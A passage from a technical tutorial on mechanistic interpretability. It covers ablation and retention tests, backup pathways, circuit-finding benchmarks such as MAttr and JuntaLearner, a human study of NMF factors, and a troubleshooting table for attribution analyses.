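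Holding later components fixed does not always help. Fixing all of them limits the test to the component's direct effect on the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also fixed later components while training *JuntaLearner*, a method that learns which groups of attention heads have the largest joint effect. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen heads scored worse on every measure when all eligible later components were fixed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the chosen heads were more specific to the task but less effective.

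It makes sense to run the ablation twice, once with later components held fixed and once with them free to change. If the effect is large only when they are fixed, the factor contributed to this output but the network has a substitute for it. Removing the factor and the suspected substitute together can confirm this.

Errors in the attributions are the other main explanation for a mismatch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes several known problems, including a bias that the softmax introduces into gradient-based estimates. It also describes Guided-AP, a method that measures a few effects exactly, learns where the fast estimates are wrong, and corrects the rest.

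### Keeping only the factor

The opposite test removes everything except the factor and measures how much of the output remains. On the scale used above, the output is 4 with the network intact and −2 without any candidates, so a factor that keeps the output at 2 has a retention score of (2 + 2) / 6 = 0.67. Researchers usually call this score faithfulness.

If every component simply added its share to the output, a group's retention score would equal its removal score, so a difference between them indicates interaction. In the capped sum of two units, either unit alone preserves the full output, so removing the other changes nothing. In the minimum of two units that are both at 1, removing either one eliminates the output, so keeping only one preserves none of it. If a group scores 0.67 on retention and 0.5 on removal, other components can probably substitute for part of its contribution.

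A high retention score can also come from a pathway that the intact network did not use. In the example of the primary and its backup, keeping only the backup retains 83% of the output (2.5 out of 3), even though the backup was inactive and contributed nothing to the original output.

Khakzar and colleagues showed that this can happen on a large scale. They deliberately designed a pruning algorithm for VGG16 to go wrong. At each step, it removed the active neuron that seemed to matter least, but it never removed inactive ones. As it removed neurons, some inactive ones became active and began to support the output. When 10% of the neurons were left, about 69% of them had been inactive in the original network.

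An existing pruning method also kept some neurons that had originally been inactive, although it was not designed to find them. They made up about 8% of the neurons it selected with the usual starting values, and more with random starting values. The researchers then generated images that maximized the response of each pruned network. For most of the pruning methods, these images resembled noise, but when neurons were chosen by contribution, the images showed recognizable parts of the original object.

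Choosing components by their contribution relative to a zero baseline rules out inactive neurons, but the chosen neurons' activations can still change when the other components are removed. The analyst should therefore compare the kept components' activations in the reduced network with their original values. If the output is preserved but the activations are very different, the reduced network is probably computing the output in a new way.

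### Tests with known answers

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the true explanation, so researchers can only check a method against further experiments. They can instead train a network to use a mechanism they chose in advance. Mueller and colleagues did this for the names test and used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each method's scores separated the connections in the planted mechanism from the rest.

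They also tested methods on four ordinary language models and four kinds of task. For each method, they kept the highest-ranked 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and computed the retention score each time. One summary, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between these scores and 1.

| Method | Planted mechanism (AUROC, higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 Small (distance, lower is better) | Names, Llama-3.1-8B (distance) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B (distance) |
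|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Same, with integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The fast estimates ranked connections well, though less well on the science questions. Subnetworks made of whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing connections, so these subnetworks could not be very small.

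Exact patching scored below chance on the planted mechanism. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, and they point out that it changes one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. Either way, the result shows that measuring single effects exactly does not guarantee finding the right mechanism. A network trained to use a planted mechanism may also differ from one that learned its own, so success on a planted mechanism is encouraging but not decisive.

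#### The latest results

Several attribution-based methods have since improved on the original baselines. In their study of neurons, Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance propagation and found that it worked well for connections between larger modules in Llama 3.1.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method, MAttr, learns one score per component. Each training step keeps a random number of components, largely replaces the rest with values from a second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. After one step of simple gradient descent, the scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so further training can be seen as correcting that estimate.

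The figure of 5.6 is the area under the curve of retention scores, the benchmark's other summary. Subnetworks that matched the full model at every size would score 1. A score far above 1 means that the subnetworks favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose it. Such subnetworks are useful for finding what supports an answer, but they don't accurately describe how the full model behaves.

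Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this summary has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large subnetworks. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore added a measure that considers only whether the correct answer stays ahead and gives small subnetworks more weight. On this measure, MAttr beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and scored slightly below it for others.

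Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published subnetworks with those from JuntaLearner on the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the full model, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.76 and MAttr about 0.08, mostly because MAttr overshot. MAttr's retention scores rose earlier as the subnetworks grew, while JuntaLearner did better on removal and specificity. Each method did best at what it trains for. MAttr learns by removing everything outside the chosen group, while JuntaLearner learns by removing the group itself.

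These tests rank individual components and connections rather than factors of an attribution table. The benchmark's other track is closer to a test of groups, because it evaluates which directions in a layer carry a particular concept. On that track, SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. When Gemma-2 2B answered easy science questions, for example, interventions on selected neurons gave the expected answer 82% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for selected SAE features. A method that learned its directions from examples of the concept reached 88%.

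### Whether people understand the factors

A factor that passes every causal test can still be meaningless to the person reading the explanation. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people recognize patterns more easily in NMF factors than in single neurons. They recruited 481 participants for three online experiments with two image classifiers.

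In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or factor and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Factors | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, with similar kinds of object in both sets | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with similar kinds of object in both sets | 81.5% | 77.1% |

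The second experiment corrected a flaw in the first, where people could sometimes answer by noticing that only one set showed animals. The researchers acknowledge that the correction was only partial. In this experiment, factors reduced the error rate on ResNet-50 by more than a third. Accuracy for factors rose in deeper layers, while the trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically significant.

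These are factors of activations, so the study is better evidence for NMF than for attributions. The researchers did use activation times gradient to check that the factors mattered to the network's decisions. The factors were about as important as the matching neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG16.

The task also tests whether participants can recognize a pattern, which is easier than understanding how it affects the output. A participant can see that a set of images shares a striped texture without knowing whether the stripes raised or lowered a class score. A study of attribution factors would need to test that knowledge too, for instance by having people predict how the output changes when the experimenter removes a factor.

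### Common failures and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions do not add up to the change in the target | Too few steps, or a rule without completeness | Use more steps, or switch to integrated gradients |
| Large remainder on one input | The input is unusual and had little influence on the groups | Factor that input separately, or together with similar ones |
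| Large remainder on most inputs | Too few factors, or contributions that do not form groups | Add factors, and if the remainder barely shrinks, report individual components |
| A factor disappears with a new seed | Several solutions fit about equally well | Keep only the factors that recur, or try fewer factors |
| Opposite signs in one factor | Channels that counteract each other, or correlated features that share credit arbitrarily | Remove the positive and negative parts separately, on inputs where the features do not occur together |
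| A factor is almost a single channel | The network uses that channel alone, or the factorization is only selecting channels | Compare with a plain ranking of channels, and describe it as a channel |
| Factors survive random weights in later layers | The activations dominate the attributions | Keep the signs, and compare with factors of the activations |
| High attribution but no ablation effect | A backup takes over, or the gradient estimate is wrong | Hold later components fixed, remove suspected backups too, and measure a sample of effects exactly |
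| Low attribution but a large ablation effect | Saturation, or a replacement value the network never produces | Use integrated gradients, and patch in values from real inputs |
| Removing the factor damages many other outputs | The factor does general work | Subtract the damage to other tasks, or explain the difference between two outputs |
| Keeping the factor preserves the output, but removing it changes little | The network has a substitute, or the reduced network uses a new pathway | Check that the kept components have their original activations |
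| The factor passes the causal tests, but people cannot name it | It merges several patterns | Use more factors, or factor an earlier layer on the inputs where it is strongest |
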